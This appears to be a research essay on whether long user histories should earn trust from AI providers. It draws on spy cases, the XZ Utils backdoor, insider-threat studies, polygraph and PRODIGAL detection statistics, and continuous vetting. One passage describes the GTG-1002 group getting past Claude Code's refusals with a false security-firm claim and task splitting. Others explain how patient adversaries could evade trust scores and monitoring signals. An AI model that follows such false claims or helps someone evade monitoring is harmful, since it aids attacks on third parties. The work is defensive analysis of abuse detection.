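At least six of the 150 people in Herbig and Wiskoff's study received or kept a security clearance while they were already spying. Six is therefore a minimum for the number who planned ahead, which Herbig and Wiskoff do not count. Three of the six, James Clark, Theresa Squillacote and Glenn Souther, were spying when they applied for a clearance. Clark had been spying for ten years when he lied on his application about his involvement in radical groups. He received the clearance in 1986, and the Army renewed it in 1992.

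Reviews of people who already had access did not reliably expose spies either. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations during the seven years he sold secrets, even though he lived lavishly and told conflicting stories to explain it. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that the reviews assessed whether a person seemed reliable and were not designed to find active spies.

They also found that the most damaging losses came from people who had held positions of trust for some years, not from young recruits. The government nevertheless spent most of its vetting effort on new applicants. AI providers could make the same mistake by checking users carefully at enrollment and then relying on the result for years.

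### The planners who were missing from the count

The conclusion that few spies plan ahead has a weakness, because a spy who prepares well may take much longer to catch. For example, three agents who worked for Cuba are not among the 150 people in the earlier PERSEREC study, but they are among the 209 in a later one, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017).

Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student. She began working for the US government in 1989, and her spying did not become public until 2013. Kendall Myers and his wife began spying for Cuba in the late 1970s. Their recruiter told Myers to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets, and in 1985 he took a State Department post that came with a clearance. The FBI arrested the couple in 2009. Velazquez recruited the third agent, Ana Montes.

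All three were active during the period the 2002 study covers. Including them means that at least six people, rather than three, were already working for a foreign service when they got their access. That is still a small share of the known spies, but the share among undetected spies could be quite different.

The same problem affects figures on how long spies last. Herbig divided the 209 people by when they began.

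| Began spying | Caught before passing anything | Spied for less than 1 year | Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | Spied for 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

Herbig describes the fall in long spying careers as heartening. The fall may well reflect better counterintelligence, but some of it could be only apparent, because investigators have had decades to find people who began in the 1960s. Someone who began in 2008 and was still spying undetected when Herbig compiled the data could not appear in the table.

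Some planners get caught quickly, usually because they are impatient. Edward Buchanan offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in 1985, while he was still in Air Force training and had no secrets to sell. He intended to start spying once his clearance came through, but Air Force investigators caught him in a sting. If he had waited for the clearance before making the offers, they would have had much less reason to notice him.

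### Ana Montes

Montes met Velazquez in 1984, when both were studying at Johns Hopkins University. Velazquez befriended her and recruited her for Cuban intelligence. In March 1985, the two travelled to Cuba on false passports for training, which included practice lie-detector tests.

Later that year, Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became the top intelligence official on Cuba. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. It acted quickly after the 11 September attacks because it feared she would reveal the American response.

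Herbig writes that Montes reported to Cuba over 17 years, so she cannot have spent long building trust before she abused it. She built her reputation while she was spying. Similarly, if a detector missed a user's abuse, that abuse would add to the user's trust score.

### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence about three years later, in 1979. The FBI arrested him in February 2001. Herbig and Wiskoff list him among the most successful American spies, judged by how long they lasted and how much damage they seemed to have done.

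Robert Hanssen spied from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991, and from 1999 until his arrest. The second break lasted about eight years, longer than the average bank fraudster in the CERT study waited before stealing anything. An employer reviewing his recent conduct in 1998 would have seen several years without espionage. A long quiet period can mean that an adversary has stopped for good, but it can also mean they are being careful or have no current buyer.

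### The XZ Utils backdoor

The XZ Utils case is closer to an AI provider's situation because the adversary earned trust entirely through online behaviour. XZ Utils is a free data compression package that comes with many versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years.

In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small improvement, the first of many useful contributions. In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Those accounts had little other history, and many people who have studied the case suspect they belonged to the same operation. By early 2023, Jia Tan was a maintainer who could change the code directly, and soon began to publish new versions.

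In February 2024, about 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and made the backdoor public on 29 March, before the new version had reached most Linux computers.

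The pressure from the other accounts suggests a plan from early on, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The person's intentions may have changed, or somebody else may have taken over the account. If the plan did exist from early on, Jia Tan was a patient adversary who did more than two years of real work to obtain rights that a stranger would not have received. The abuse lasted only about five weeks before it was discovered, but a single release could have compromised a very large number of computers.

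To build trust, Jia Tan had to do skilled work that benefited the project, and lost the position as soon as Freund exposed the backdoor. A patient adversary using an AI system would usually have much less work to do and much less to lose. Harmless requests require little skill, and each one gets the adversary something useful. The adversary could also automate the requests and run many accounts at once.

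### Abuse of AI systems without a long wait

An adversary has no reason to wait if a quicker method works. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases.

The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were carrying out defensive tests. They also split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic says this is how they got past the model's refusals. A false claim about one's job takes seconds to make, and if the model believes it, an adversary has little to gain from months of harmless use.

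Adversaries' incentives would change if models became better at rejecting such claims and providers began to reward good conduct, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it does now. Adversaries' current methods are therefore a poor guide to what they would do under a trust score.

Buying or stealing an old account also avoids the wait, and the account's age then provides no information about the person using it.

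### How much a long record proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to say what a clean history is worth. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the number of adversaries for each honest user:

odds after a clean period = odds before × P(clean | adversary) / P(clean | honest)

A year without a flag is evidence that a user is honest only if adversaries are less likely than honest users to go that long unflagged. If adversaries are half as likely, a clean year halves the odds that the user is an adversary. If they are equally likely, the clean year provides no evidence.

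A hypothetical provider has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are adversaries, so the base rate of adversaries is 0.1%. Eighty of the adversaries are impatient and soon ask for something harmful, so each year the provider flags 90% of those who remain. The other 20 are patient and behave exactly like honest users, so the provider flags them at the same rate as honest users, 1% a year. It removes everyone it flags.

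| Years without a flag | Impatient adversaries left | Patient adversaries left | Honest users left | Adversaries per 100,000 remaining users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 99,900 | 100 |
| 1 | 8 | 19.8 | 98,901 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 19.6 | 97,912 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 96,933 | 20 |

The first clean year reduces the share of adversaries by almost three quarters, but the third has hardly any effect. However long the provider waits, the share will not fall below about 20 per 100,000, because the last adversaries left look like honest users. After two years, 96% of the remaining adversaries are patient.

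These numbers are invented, and a real provider would not know how many of its adversaries were patient. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. As long as some adversaries can imitate honest users, a longer clean history should at some point stop increasing trust. Without decay, Hu and colleagues' trust score has no such point, because further safe messages always allow more harmful ones.

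Rewarding tenure would also change the numbers. Some of the 80 impatient adversaries would learn to wait, which would raise the floor. A provider that measures how well tenure predicts good conduct today therefore can't assume that it will predict conduct as well once it affects access.

### When a clean record is weaker still

The example assumes that the provider catches most impatient adversaries within a year. The fraud figures suggest that organisations can be much slower. Suppose that a bank is equally likely to discover an active fraud in any month, and that discovery takes 32 months on average. A fraudster would then have a 69% chance of going undetected for one year, a 47% chance for two years and a 15% chance for five. A year without a flag would reduce the odds that someone had been stealing throughout that year by less than a third.

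An AI provider may do much better than this, because it can screen every request automatically. It may flag an obviously harmful request within seconds, but never flag one that looks like ordinary professional work. A year without flags is therefore fairly good evidence that a user has not made crude attempts at misuse, but weak evidence about anything subtler.

In some groups, a record with no flags could count slightly against a user. Penetration testers, for example, often ask for things that resemble attacks. Suppose a provider wrongly flags 20% of honest testers each year, but flags only 0.1% of adversaries who claim to be testers and ask only for help with spreadsheets while they wait. Each clean year then multiplies the odds that such a user is an adversary by about 1.25, and three clean years nearly double them. This would not justify suspecting anyone, because so few users are adversaries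 and many honest testers also have clean records. But the provider should check whether the record resembles the work the user claims to do, not just whether it contains any flags.

### Users who change their minds

The calculation above concerns people who were adversaries from the start. Most of the known spies and at least some of the bank fraudsters were not.

A long honest record makes these people more trustworthy only if their risk of turning falls with time. If one honest user in 10,000 turned each year, regardless of how long they had used the system, a user with five honest years would be as likely to turn in the next year as one who joined yesterday. The real risk might fall with time if people become more attached to their work, or rise if they collect debts and grievances. Neither CERT nor PERSEREC can settle this, because that would require records of how long comparable honest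 people served without turning.

A long-standing user who starts misusing an AI system can also do more harm than a newcomer if the provider has expanded their access. The accountant in the CERT study could steal for six years because her employer had given her sole control of the accounts. Even if five years of good behavior made a user somewhat less likely to misuse the system, a provider would have to weigh that against the greater damage the user could do.

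## Warning signs before insider abuse, and which of them an AI provider can see

Length of service is a weak guide to who will abuse trust, so employers also look for precursors, which are observable behaviours that come before abuse and might warn of it. Many known insiders showed some precursors, but researchers have rarely checked how often honest colleagues behave the same way. This makes it hard to say how much the insiders' employers could have learned from them. Many of the best-known precursors also occur at work or at home, where an AI provider can't see them.

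### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes four kinds of factors that tend to build up before an insider does harm.

The path starts with predispositions that people bring to the job. These include alcoholism and other conditions that affect judgment, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to criminals or adversaries. In one study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had problems with alcohol. Shaw and Sellers stress that only a small minority of people with such traits ever harm their employer.

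Personal, professional or financial stressors then put pressure on these weaknesses. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, lost his mother suddenly, and about a year later his wife was diagnosed with cancer. He did most of his spying during the roughly three years before she died of it. An unpublished analysis from 2010 found that 92% of the insiders it covered had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Most honest employees have probably had such an experience too.

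Next comes concerning behaviour, such as quarrels, security violations, financial misconduct or unreported foreign travel. Robert Hanssen, for example, hacked into his supervisor's computer.

Finally, the organisation responds badly, and may do too little or be too harsh. The US Army did too little with Chelsea Manning, who gave a huge number of secret files to WikiLeaks in 2010. After Manning had a violent episode and was demoted, the Army took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems. In a case of excessive harshness, a company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he hacked the company. He said he did it because the security staff had humiliated him.

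The factors appear in roughly this order, and the risk rises as they accumulate. Very few employees experience all of them, and good management can still stop someone from progressing further. Shaw and Sellers suggest scoring each factor and adding up the scores to help investigators decide which cases to look at first. But they acknowledge that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

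### How many insiders showed signs

The US Secret Service and CERT, whose later work on bank fraud appears above, published a series of reports on insider incidents that occurred between 1996 and 2002. Separate reports cover banking and finance (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), information technology and telecommunications (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008), and government (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008).

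| | Banking and finance | IT and telecoms | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 23 incidents, 26 insiders | 52 incidents, 57 insiders | 36 incidents, 38 insiders |
| Most common type | Fraud (15 incidents) | Sabotage (30 incidents, 6 of them with data theft) | Fraud (21 incidents) |
| Concerning behaviour beforehand | 39% | 55% | 43% |
| Seen by others as disgruntled | 19% or 56% | 32% | At most 21% |
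| Noticeable planning | 31% | 44% | 60% |
| Earlier arrests | 27% | 38% | 31% |

The banking report's 27% figure for concerning behaviour counts insiders whose behaviour was unknown as having shown none. The table uses only the 18 insiders whose behaviour was known, seven of whom had worried a supervisor or colleague. This is closer to the method in the other two reports, and it makes the sectors look more alike. With such small samples, the remaining differences could be due to chance.

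The banking figure for disgruntlement is unreliable because the text gives 19% of the 26 insiders, or five people, but a footnote gives nine of the 16 with known data.

The "concerning behaviour" was often ordinary. In the IT cases it included lateness, absence, arguments and poor work. The banking examples included complaints about pay and more use of a mobile phone at the office.

The planning figures also need careful interpretation, because researchers who already knew the outcome judged what someone could have noticed. In 85% of the banking incidents, somebody else knew at least part of the insider's plans or activities, but these people were mostly accomplices or stood to benefit. Co-workers knew in only 22% of incidents. Shaw and Sellers cite the banking report for a noticeable-planning figure of 37%, but the report gives 31%.

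### Angry saboteurs and ordinary-looking thieves

The critical path fits sabotage best. An earlier report in the same series, on 49 incidents of sabotage, found that a bad event at work had triggered most of them and that most of the insiders had already behaved in a concerning way at work. In the IT and telecoms study, where sabotage was common, 56% of insiders had a grievance, nearly always about work.

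The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), a CERT training course, describes a typical saboteur. A system administrator with a history of drug use complained of doing all the work, often came in late and was demoted. After learning that the employer planned to dismiss them, the administrator planted a program to delete every file on the company's servers, and told a co-worker the day before to expect something serious.

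People who steal data are usually less conspicuous than saboteurs. According to the course, they typically work on site, during the day, with authorized access, while saboteurs typically attack remotely and outside working hours. Revenge was a motive in only 15 of 155 thefts of intellectual property. Before the thefts, insiders had commonly resigned or planned to join a competitor, which honest employees also do.

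Fraud can look even more like ordinary work. In 87% of the banking incidents, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. One of these insiders was a well-paid, respected salesman who committed credit card fraud after ten years of outstanding service. In the government study, 84% of insiders had no recorded violation of their organisation's policies. But fraud is not always well hidden, since that study also had the highest rate of noticeable planning.

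Signs of espionage can be similarly ambiguous. Shaw and Sellers mention that Ana Montes left a crisis meeting at the Pentagon and alienated colleagues. Both seem suspicious in hindsight, but many loyal analysts must have done the same.

When the institute prepared the course, CERT's collection contained 359 cases that involved only fraud, 180 that involved only data theft and 156 that involved only sabotage. Sabotage, which has the clearest emotional signs, was the least common of the three. A patient adversary who wants help from an AI system probably resembles a fraudster or a spy more than a saboteur, because they need to keep their access and have no reason to show anger.

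A good reputation can also stop an organisation from acting on the signs it sees. Between 1997 and 2002, a currency trader in the banking study lost his bank more than $600 million while falsifying records to look like one of its stars. Auditors raised concerns, but the trader's supervisor also managed the audit department, and the auditors were told to drop the matter because the trader might get frustrated and quit.

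*A System Dynamics Model for Investigating Early Detection of Insider Threat Risk* (Moore, Mundie and Collins, 2013) describes a "trust trap", in which a supervisor who trusts an employee monitors them less and so notices fewer warning signs. The risk then seems lower, which increases the supervisor's trust. The employee may also notice that nobody is watching and become bolder. An AI provider would create the same loop if it monitored users less closely as their trust scores rose.

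### Why the rate among honest people matters

The studies above started with known offenders and worked backwards, so they show how often offenders had a given sign but not how often their honest colleagues did. An investigator needs both rates to judge how strongly a sign suggests that someone is an offender. By Bayes' rule, observing a sign multiplies the odds that a person is an offender by the sign's likelihood ratio, which is its rate among offenders divided by its rate among honest people.

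Suppose 55% of offenders show concerning behaviour, as in the IT and telecoms study. The rates for honest colleagues in the table below are invented, because the study did not measure them.

| Honest colleagues who show the sign | Effect on the odds if the sign appears | Effect on the odds if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Multiplied by 27.5 | Multiplied by 0.46 |
| 5% | Multiplied by 11 | Multiplied by 0.47 |
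| 25% | Multiplied by 2.2 | Multiplied by 0.60 |
| 55% | No change | No change |

A warning sign that is rare among honest employees is a good reason to look more closely at someone who shows it. If a quarter of honest employees show it, which seems possible for lateness and arguments, the sign only about doubles the odds that the person is an offender. Very few employees are offenders, so the person is still almost certainly honest.

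The last column shows that, on this evidence, a clean record proves little. Because 45% of the offenders showed no concerning behaviour, its absence lowers the odds that someone is an offender by at most 55%, however rare such behaviour is among honest people.

The 55% figure may be too high. Investigators examine a known offender's past in detail and ask colleagues what they remember, but nobody does this for an honest employee. Offenders who behave oddly may also be easier to catch, which would leave quieter offenders out of the sample.

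Adding up points for several signs, as Shaw and Sellers propose, could also mislead investigators. Lateness, poor reviews and quarrels with a supervisor often have the same cause, such as a bad year. If an investigator counts them as three independent pieces of evidence, an honest employee who is struggling will look much more dangerous than they are.

### Anger in ordinary email

*How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I* (Shaw, Payri and colleagues, 2013) measured warning signs in ordinary office email. It introduced two scales, one for negative feeling in a message and one for signs of insider risk, such as preparations for an attack or a sense of victimhood. The researchers applied both scales to a random sample of emails from Enron, an American energy company, and compared the results with those for messages from known insiders, disgruntled employees and other groups. Both scales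 distinguished these groups from the Enron sample.

About 20% of the Enron emails were mildly negative, and fewer than 1% were more strongly negative. Fewer than 4% showed any sign of insider risk. All of those were negative to some degree, but they made up only 16.3% of the negative emails, so an employer who searched for negative emails would mostly find ones with no sign of risk.

The problem is worse when the employer judges people instead of emails. If one email in five is negative and the negative ones are spread evenly across employees, a person who sends 20 emails has a 99% chance of sending at least one negative email. Real employees differ in how much they complain, but almost everyone would eventually be flagged.

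The link between anger and risk is also partly built into the scales, because the risk scale counts accusations and blame. Enron is an awkward example of an honest workplace, since it collapsed in 2001 after a large accounting fraud.

Shaw and colleagues warn against using anger alone as a sign of risk. They cite research suggesting that people who openly make threats may be less likely to attack than people who plan quietly. MITRE's *Sentiment Analysis Research* also reports that mature insider-threat programmes find general disgruntlement too broad to be useful.

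### How experts weigh the signs

Without good data on honest employees, organisations often rely on expert judgment. In *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure* (2019), Greitzer, Purl and colleagues studied how experts use SOFIT, a large catalogue of insider warning signs. Thirteen experts rated 202 signs from 0 to 100 by how much each would worry them. Seven of the experts then each ranked 45 invented cases that listed two to five signs apiece.

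The number of signs in a case explained 26% of the variation in the rankings. The sum of the experts' ratings for those signs explained 48%, so the experts gave a lot of weight to which signs were present.

The researchers also estimated how much each type of sign raised a case in the rankings. Unusual data transfers (0.33), unusual network activity (0.32) and major security violations (0.31) had the largest weights. A bad attitude (0.23) and problems with colleagues (0.16) had smaller ones. The weights for money worries (0.07), a criminal record (0.07) and personality traits (0.02) were too small to distinguish from zero.

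This is fairly encouraging for an AI provider, which sees what users do on its system but knows little about their debts or personalities. But Greitzer and colleagues caution that expert ratings are only a substitute for evidence about which signs predict abuse. The experts may have learned from the same case studies of known offenders, and would then all miss any signs missing from those studies.

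The signs that experts rate most highly also tend to come late. An unusual data transfer, for example, may be the theft itself. Moore and colleagues point out that organisations most often notice signs of risk very late in an incident, so they want employers to collect behavioural signs as well. They believe this could cut detection times by a third to a half, but their paper presents a model for investigating the idea rather than results from a field test.

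### What an AI provider can't see

A provider normally cannot see a user's performance reviews, bank balance, drinking or quarrels at work. Some users tell an AI assistant about these things, but treating what they say as a warning sign would gain the provider little. A patient adversary would not mention such problems. Many honest people have debts and dislike their boss, and they would stop asking for help if they learned that saying so counted against them.

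When an organisation holds the account, the employer can see much of what the provider cannot. The most useful fact it could pass on may be that someone has left. In the IT and telecoms study, 47% of the insiders were former employees or contractors at the time of the incident. In one case from the banking study, a credit union dismissed a system administrator and disabled his account, but forgot to close his remote access. He took the system down for three days. An AI provider could require its business customers to remove departing staff promptly, without asking why they left.

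### What it can see

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes signs that the operator of an AI application could monitor, including repeated attempts to get around a refusal, requests that are unlike normal harmless ones, and a mismatch between what a request appears to ask for and what it resembles in meaning. It is a position paper arguing for monitoring, so it does not settle how well these signs separate adversaries from honest users.

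An AI provider is in a better position than an employer to find out how common a warning sign is among honest people. It has records of all its users, nearly all of whom are honest, so the share of all users who show the sign is a good estimate of the share of honest users who do. It would still have trouble estimating how common the sign is among adversaries, because it knows only about those it has caught.

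**Rewording a refused request** is close to the harmful act and easy to record. But honest people also rephrase requests when a model misunderstands them, and security professionals probably do so often because they meet many refusals. Rewording is a stronger warning sign when the new version hides the request's purpose than when it explains it. A planner could keep failed attempts off the trusted account by making them elsewhere. With an adaptive guardrail, however, the planner can't tell from a refusal on a new account how the trusted account would be treated, and so eventually has to risk the trusted account.

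A sudden change of subject by a user of a general assistant means little unless the new subject is dangerous, because people often change jobs, start courses, fall ill or become curious about something in the news. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how far a request is from past harmless ones. Comparing it with all users' requests would tend to flag specialists, so a provider looking for a change would have to compare each user's requests with their own past ones. An adversary can avoid a sudden change by asking about the relevant field from the start, but this takes more knowledge than building a history with months of spreadsheet work.

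**Use that does not fit the declared job** is a sign that a provider can check only for users who have described their work, as applicants to the special access programmes must. A mismatch can be innocent, because job descriptions go out of date and people use work accounts for private questions or to help a colleague. The sign could expose someone who invented a profession and doesn't know what its members normally ask. It is weakest against a real professional who misuses the system, because the harmful requests may look just like the job. The bank employees' fraud similarly resembled normal work because they used ordinary commands.

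**A new device or location.** This usually has an innocent explanation, such as a trip, a new laptop or a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. The sign is most useful for detecting stolen accounts, and may also reveal that an account has been sold. A seller who cooperates can make the handover look more natural, but the buyer would also have to imitate the seller's habits to avoid other signs. An adversary who built up the account's history personally has no reason to change devices, and neither does an honest user who later becomes malicious.

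**A jump in request volume** could reveal a user who is trying to extract as much as possible before losing access. Deadlines also cause jumps, and so does automation, since a user who starts running AI agents may send many times as many requests overnight. An adversary who needs only one answer won't cause a jump, and one who plans ahead can avoid it by going slowly, though this at least delays the harm. One insider in the banking study knew that audits were most likely at the end of a month, quarter or year, and timed his thefts to avoid them.

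All these signs become less reliable once adversaries know about them. A provider that measured them on the adversaries it had already caught would probably overestimate how well they work against adversaries who plan carefully. Signs that are hard to avoid, such as a lack of knowledge about a claimed profession, should stay more reliable than signs an adversary can avoid by waiting a week.

Combining signs can help, but only if honest users rarely show them together. Suppose a new device multiplies the odds of misuse by five and a change of subject multiplies them by three. If the two signs were independent among both honest users and adversaries, together they would multiply the odds by 15. But an honest user who starts a new job may get a new laptop, a new subject and a heavier workload in the same week.

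## What monitoring programmes have caught and missed

A provider that searches all its accounts for warning signs will mostly flag honest users, even with a good detector, because adversaries are so rare.

### The arithmetic of rare adversaries

Suppose a provider has one million users, 100 of whom are adversaries. Its detector has 80% recall, so it flags 80 of the 100. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest users. Precision, the share of flagged users who are adversaries, is 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%.

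| False-alarm rate | Adversaries flagged | Honest users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A detector that caught all 100 adversaries at a 1% false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only 1%. A detector with 80% recall could flag no more than one honest user in about 12,500 if half its flags were to be correct.

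Even a flag from the weakest of these detectors raises the probability that an account belongs to an adversary from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 126. That is enough to justify reviewing the account, but not closing it.

A false-alarm rate should also state the time period it covers. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users every month, chosen at random each time, it will have flagged about 1.2% of them after a year. Honest users are more likely to have been flagged the longer they stay, so a provider that never deletes old flags will come to distrust some long-term customers wrongly.

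The recall figure can mislead too, because it is an average over all adversaries. If 20 of 100 adversaries are patient and do nothing suspicious while they build trust, a detector with 80% recall may be catching the other 80 and missing all 20.

### The polygraph

The US Department of Energy had the same problem when it used polygraphs to screen its laboratory staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The example assumes a more accurate test than the research gave reason to expect.

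If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, and precision is 0.5%. If they raise it to protect loyal employees, only 39 of those employees fail, but examiners catch only two spies and the other eight keep their access. Precision is still about 5%, even though spies are ten times as common in this example as adversaries are in the one above.

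The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but a test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. The council said that if agencies used it at all, a failed test should only lead to a detailed investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee. Doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for people who screen positive. The council pointed out that the polygraph had no such follow-up.

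The council did think polygraphs probably deter some people and prompt others to confess. These benefits depend on people believing in the test, and the council warned that this belief could also lead agencies to relax their other precautions. If they do, a spy who has passed the test is more dangerous than one who never took it. The Department of Energy later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

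### The PRODIGAL trials

Computer records contain much more information than a polygraph chart. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a trial of automated detection on a real company's records, described in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013). Monitoring software recorded the logins, emails, file accesses, printing and browsing of about 5,500 people, roughly 1,000 actions per person per day.

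The researchers treated all this activity as innocent. A separate team led by CERT then added invented misconduct based on real cases to the records of a few users. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired over email and instant messages to steal their employer's intellectual property and start a rival company. The developers of PRODIGAL, the detection system, did not know the scenarios in advance.

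The added misconduct covered 13 users and 98 "user-days" (one person's activity on one day) in September 2012, and 6 users and 44 user-days in October. It made up about 0.08% of all user-days. The researchers ran 484 experiments on data from the two months and ranked users or user-days by how suspicious they looked.

One measure of the detectors' performance was AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious day above a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best detectors scored above 0.97, but an analyst can read only the top of the ranked list, where the results were much less impressive.

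| Detector | Month | AUC | Malicious days in the top 500 | Malicious days in the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector | September | 0.970 | 3 of 98 | 72 of 98 |
| General anomaly detector | October | 0.979 | 5 of 44 | 37 of 44 |
| Detector for a group of thieves with a leader | September | 0.806 | 43 of 98 | 48 of 98 |
| Detector for a group of thieves with a leader | October | 0.789 | 12 of 44 | 15 of 44 |

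The general detector learned which combinations of behaviour were normal. It eventually found most of the malicious days, but an analyst working through its September list would have read 500 user-days to find three malicious ones. The other detector looked for one kind of plot, which happened to resemble the inserted one. It found 43 malicious days in its first 500 and almost none after that, because it ignored days that did not fit that pattern.

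An AI provider would probably want both kinds of detector. One built around a known pattern of misuse gives reviewers a short list worth reading, while a general one might find misuse that nobody predicted. The general detector's high AUC is little indication of how much work it would create.

Rankings of users over a whole month were easier to use. One method placed all six of October's malicious users in the top 5%, so an analyst could have found them by checking at most about 275 people.

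The general detector did best when it compared each day with the same user's other days. This comparison exposes a sudden theft, but somebody who takes a little every day would look normal. The detector also depended on many weak signs, and removing the 29 features that varied least lowered its AUC for September from 0.970 to 0.793.

Senator and colleagues called the results encouraging but the system "not yet ready for deployment". A follow-up, *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, covered 16 months and combined many detectors into one. The combined detector came within 5% of the best individual detectors, which is useful because nobody knows beforehand which detector will be best. By then, the developers were preparing the system for operational users.

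Neither trial reports that the system caught a real insider. If the company employed any, the scoring would have counted detecting them as a false alarm. The inserted misconduct also came from known cases, so the trials can't show how the detectors would handle insiders who behave differently from those already caught.

### Continuous vetting of clearance holders

The largest monitoring programme with published figures is probably the US government's continuous vetting of its workforce. The government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every few years, but now checks them continuously against criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the checks, assesses whether each alert is valid, investigates if necessary, and decides whether the person keeps the clearance (DCSA, 2022).

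Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) describes an early case in which an employee turned out to be wanted for attempted murder and assault. The alert came five and a half years before the next scheduled reinvestigation.

In figures presented to industry, DCSA (2021) reported 44,000 valid alerts about 16,000 people. Of these alerts, 19,000 were "actionable", and 43% contained information that was new to the agency. Since 19,000 is 43% of 44,000, the actionable alerts seem to be the ones with new information. In the other 57% of cases, the employee or somebody else had already reported the problem.

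In the same figures, the time gained over waiting for the next reinvestigation was two years and seven months for people with Top Secret clearances, and seven years and one month for those with Secret clearances. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the end of 2025 gives similar estimates of three and seven years. The council, which oversees the reform, counts about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled.

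These are improvements on a system that might not have checked somebody for a decade. But the time gained is an upper estimate of the benefit, because an employer may well learn of some problems, such as an employee's imprisonment, before the next reinvestigation.

An actionable alert is only new information that needs review, as Jones points out in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*. Much of this information concerns arrests. In the part of the programme that reports FBI criminal records, 1,258 of 2,232 alerts in part of 2024 were for arrests, according to ClearanceJobs (2024). An arrest may be relevant to a person's reliability, but a careful spy with no debts and no criminal record would not trigger any of these checks.

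Published figures do not show how many spies, leakers or thieves continuous vetting has stopped. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, most agencies said that continuous vetting reduced risk, saved money or had other benefits, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, a news story reposted by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians. The survey recorded the agencies' opinions and did not measure outcomes. Even basic data on the vetting system have been unreliable. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledged that GAO had found 86% of agencies' data on processing times inaccurate, and had found similar problems with other measures.

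The government now depends on this system much more. It retired routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, when 78% of the workforce it vets was enrolled. In the same quarter, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) rated progress on managing risk "Poor" because delays in improving continuous vetting limited its effectiveness.

### Jack Teixeira

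Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw some of what he was doing, though databases would not have revealed it. Teixeira was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit and held a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

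An Air Force Inspector General inquiry, published in December 2023, found that members of Teixeira's unit knew of as many as four occasions when he had done something questionable. They had seen him look at intelligence he did not need for his job and take notes on it, and supervisors had told him to stop. A few people who knew more deliberately withheld some of it from security officials because they feared an overreaction.

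According to the inquiry, if any of these people had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted his access and stopped the leaks several months earlier. The unit also had no controls to monitor printing, and staff sometimes worked alone for hours. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

The signs reached people who did not pass them on, so better detection would not have solved this problem. An AI provider could fail in the same way if one team saw a flagged conversation, another knew that the customer's claimed employer did not exist, and the team that controlled access heard about neither. People are also more willing to report a colleague or customer when they expect the report to lead to questions instead of an immediate ban.

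### How insiders are usually found

People uncover most known insider fraud. In a 2024 study of 1,921 cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that 43% were detected through tips, more than half of them from employees. Internal audits detected 14% and reviews by managers 13%, while automated monitoring of transactions and data detected only 5%.

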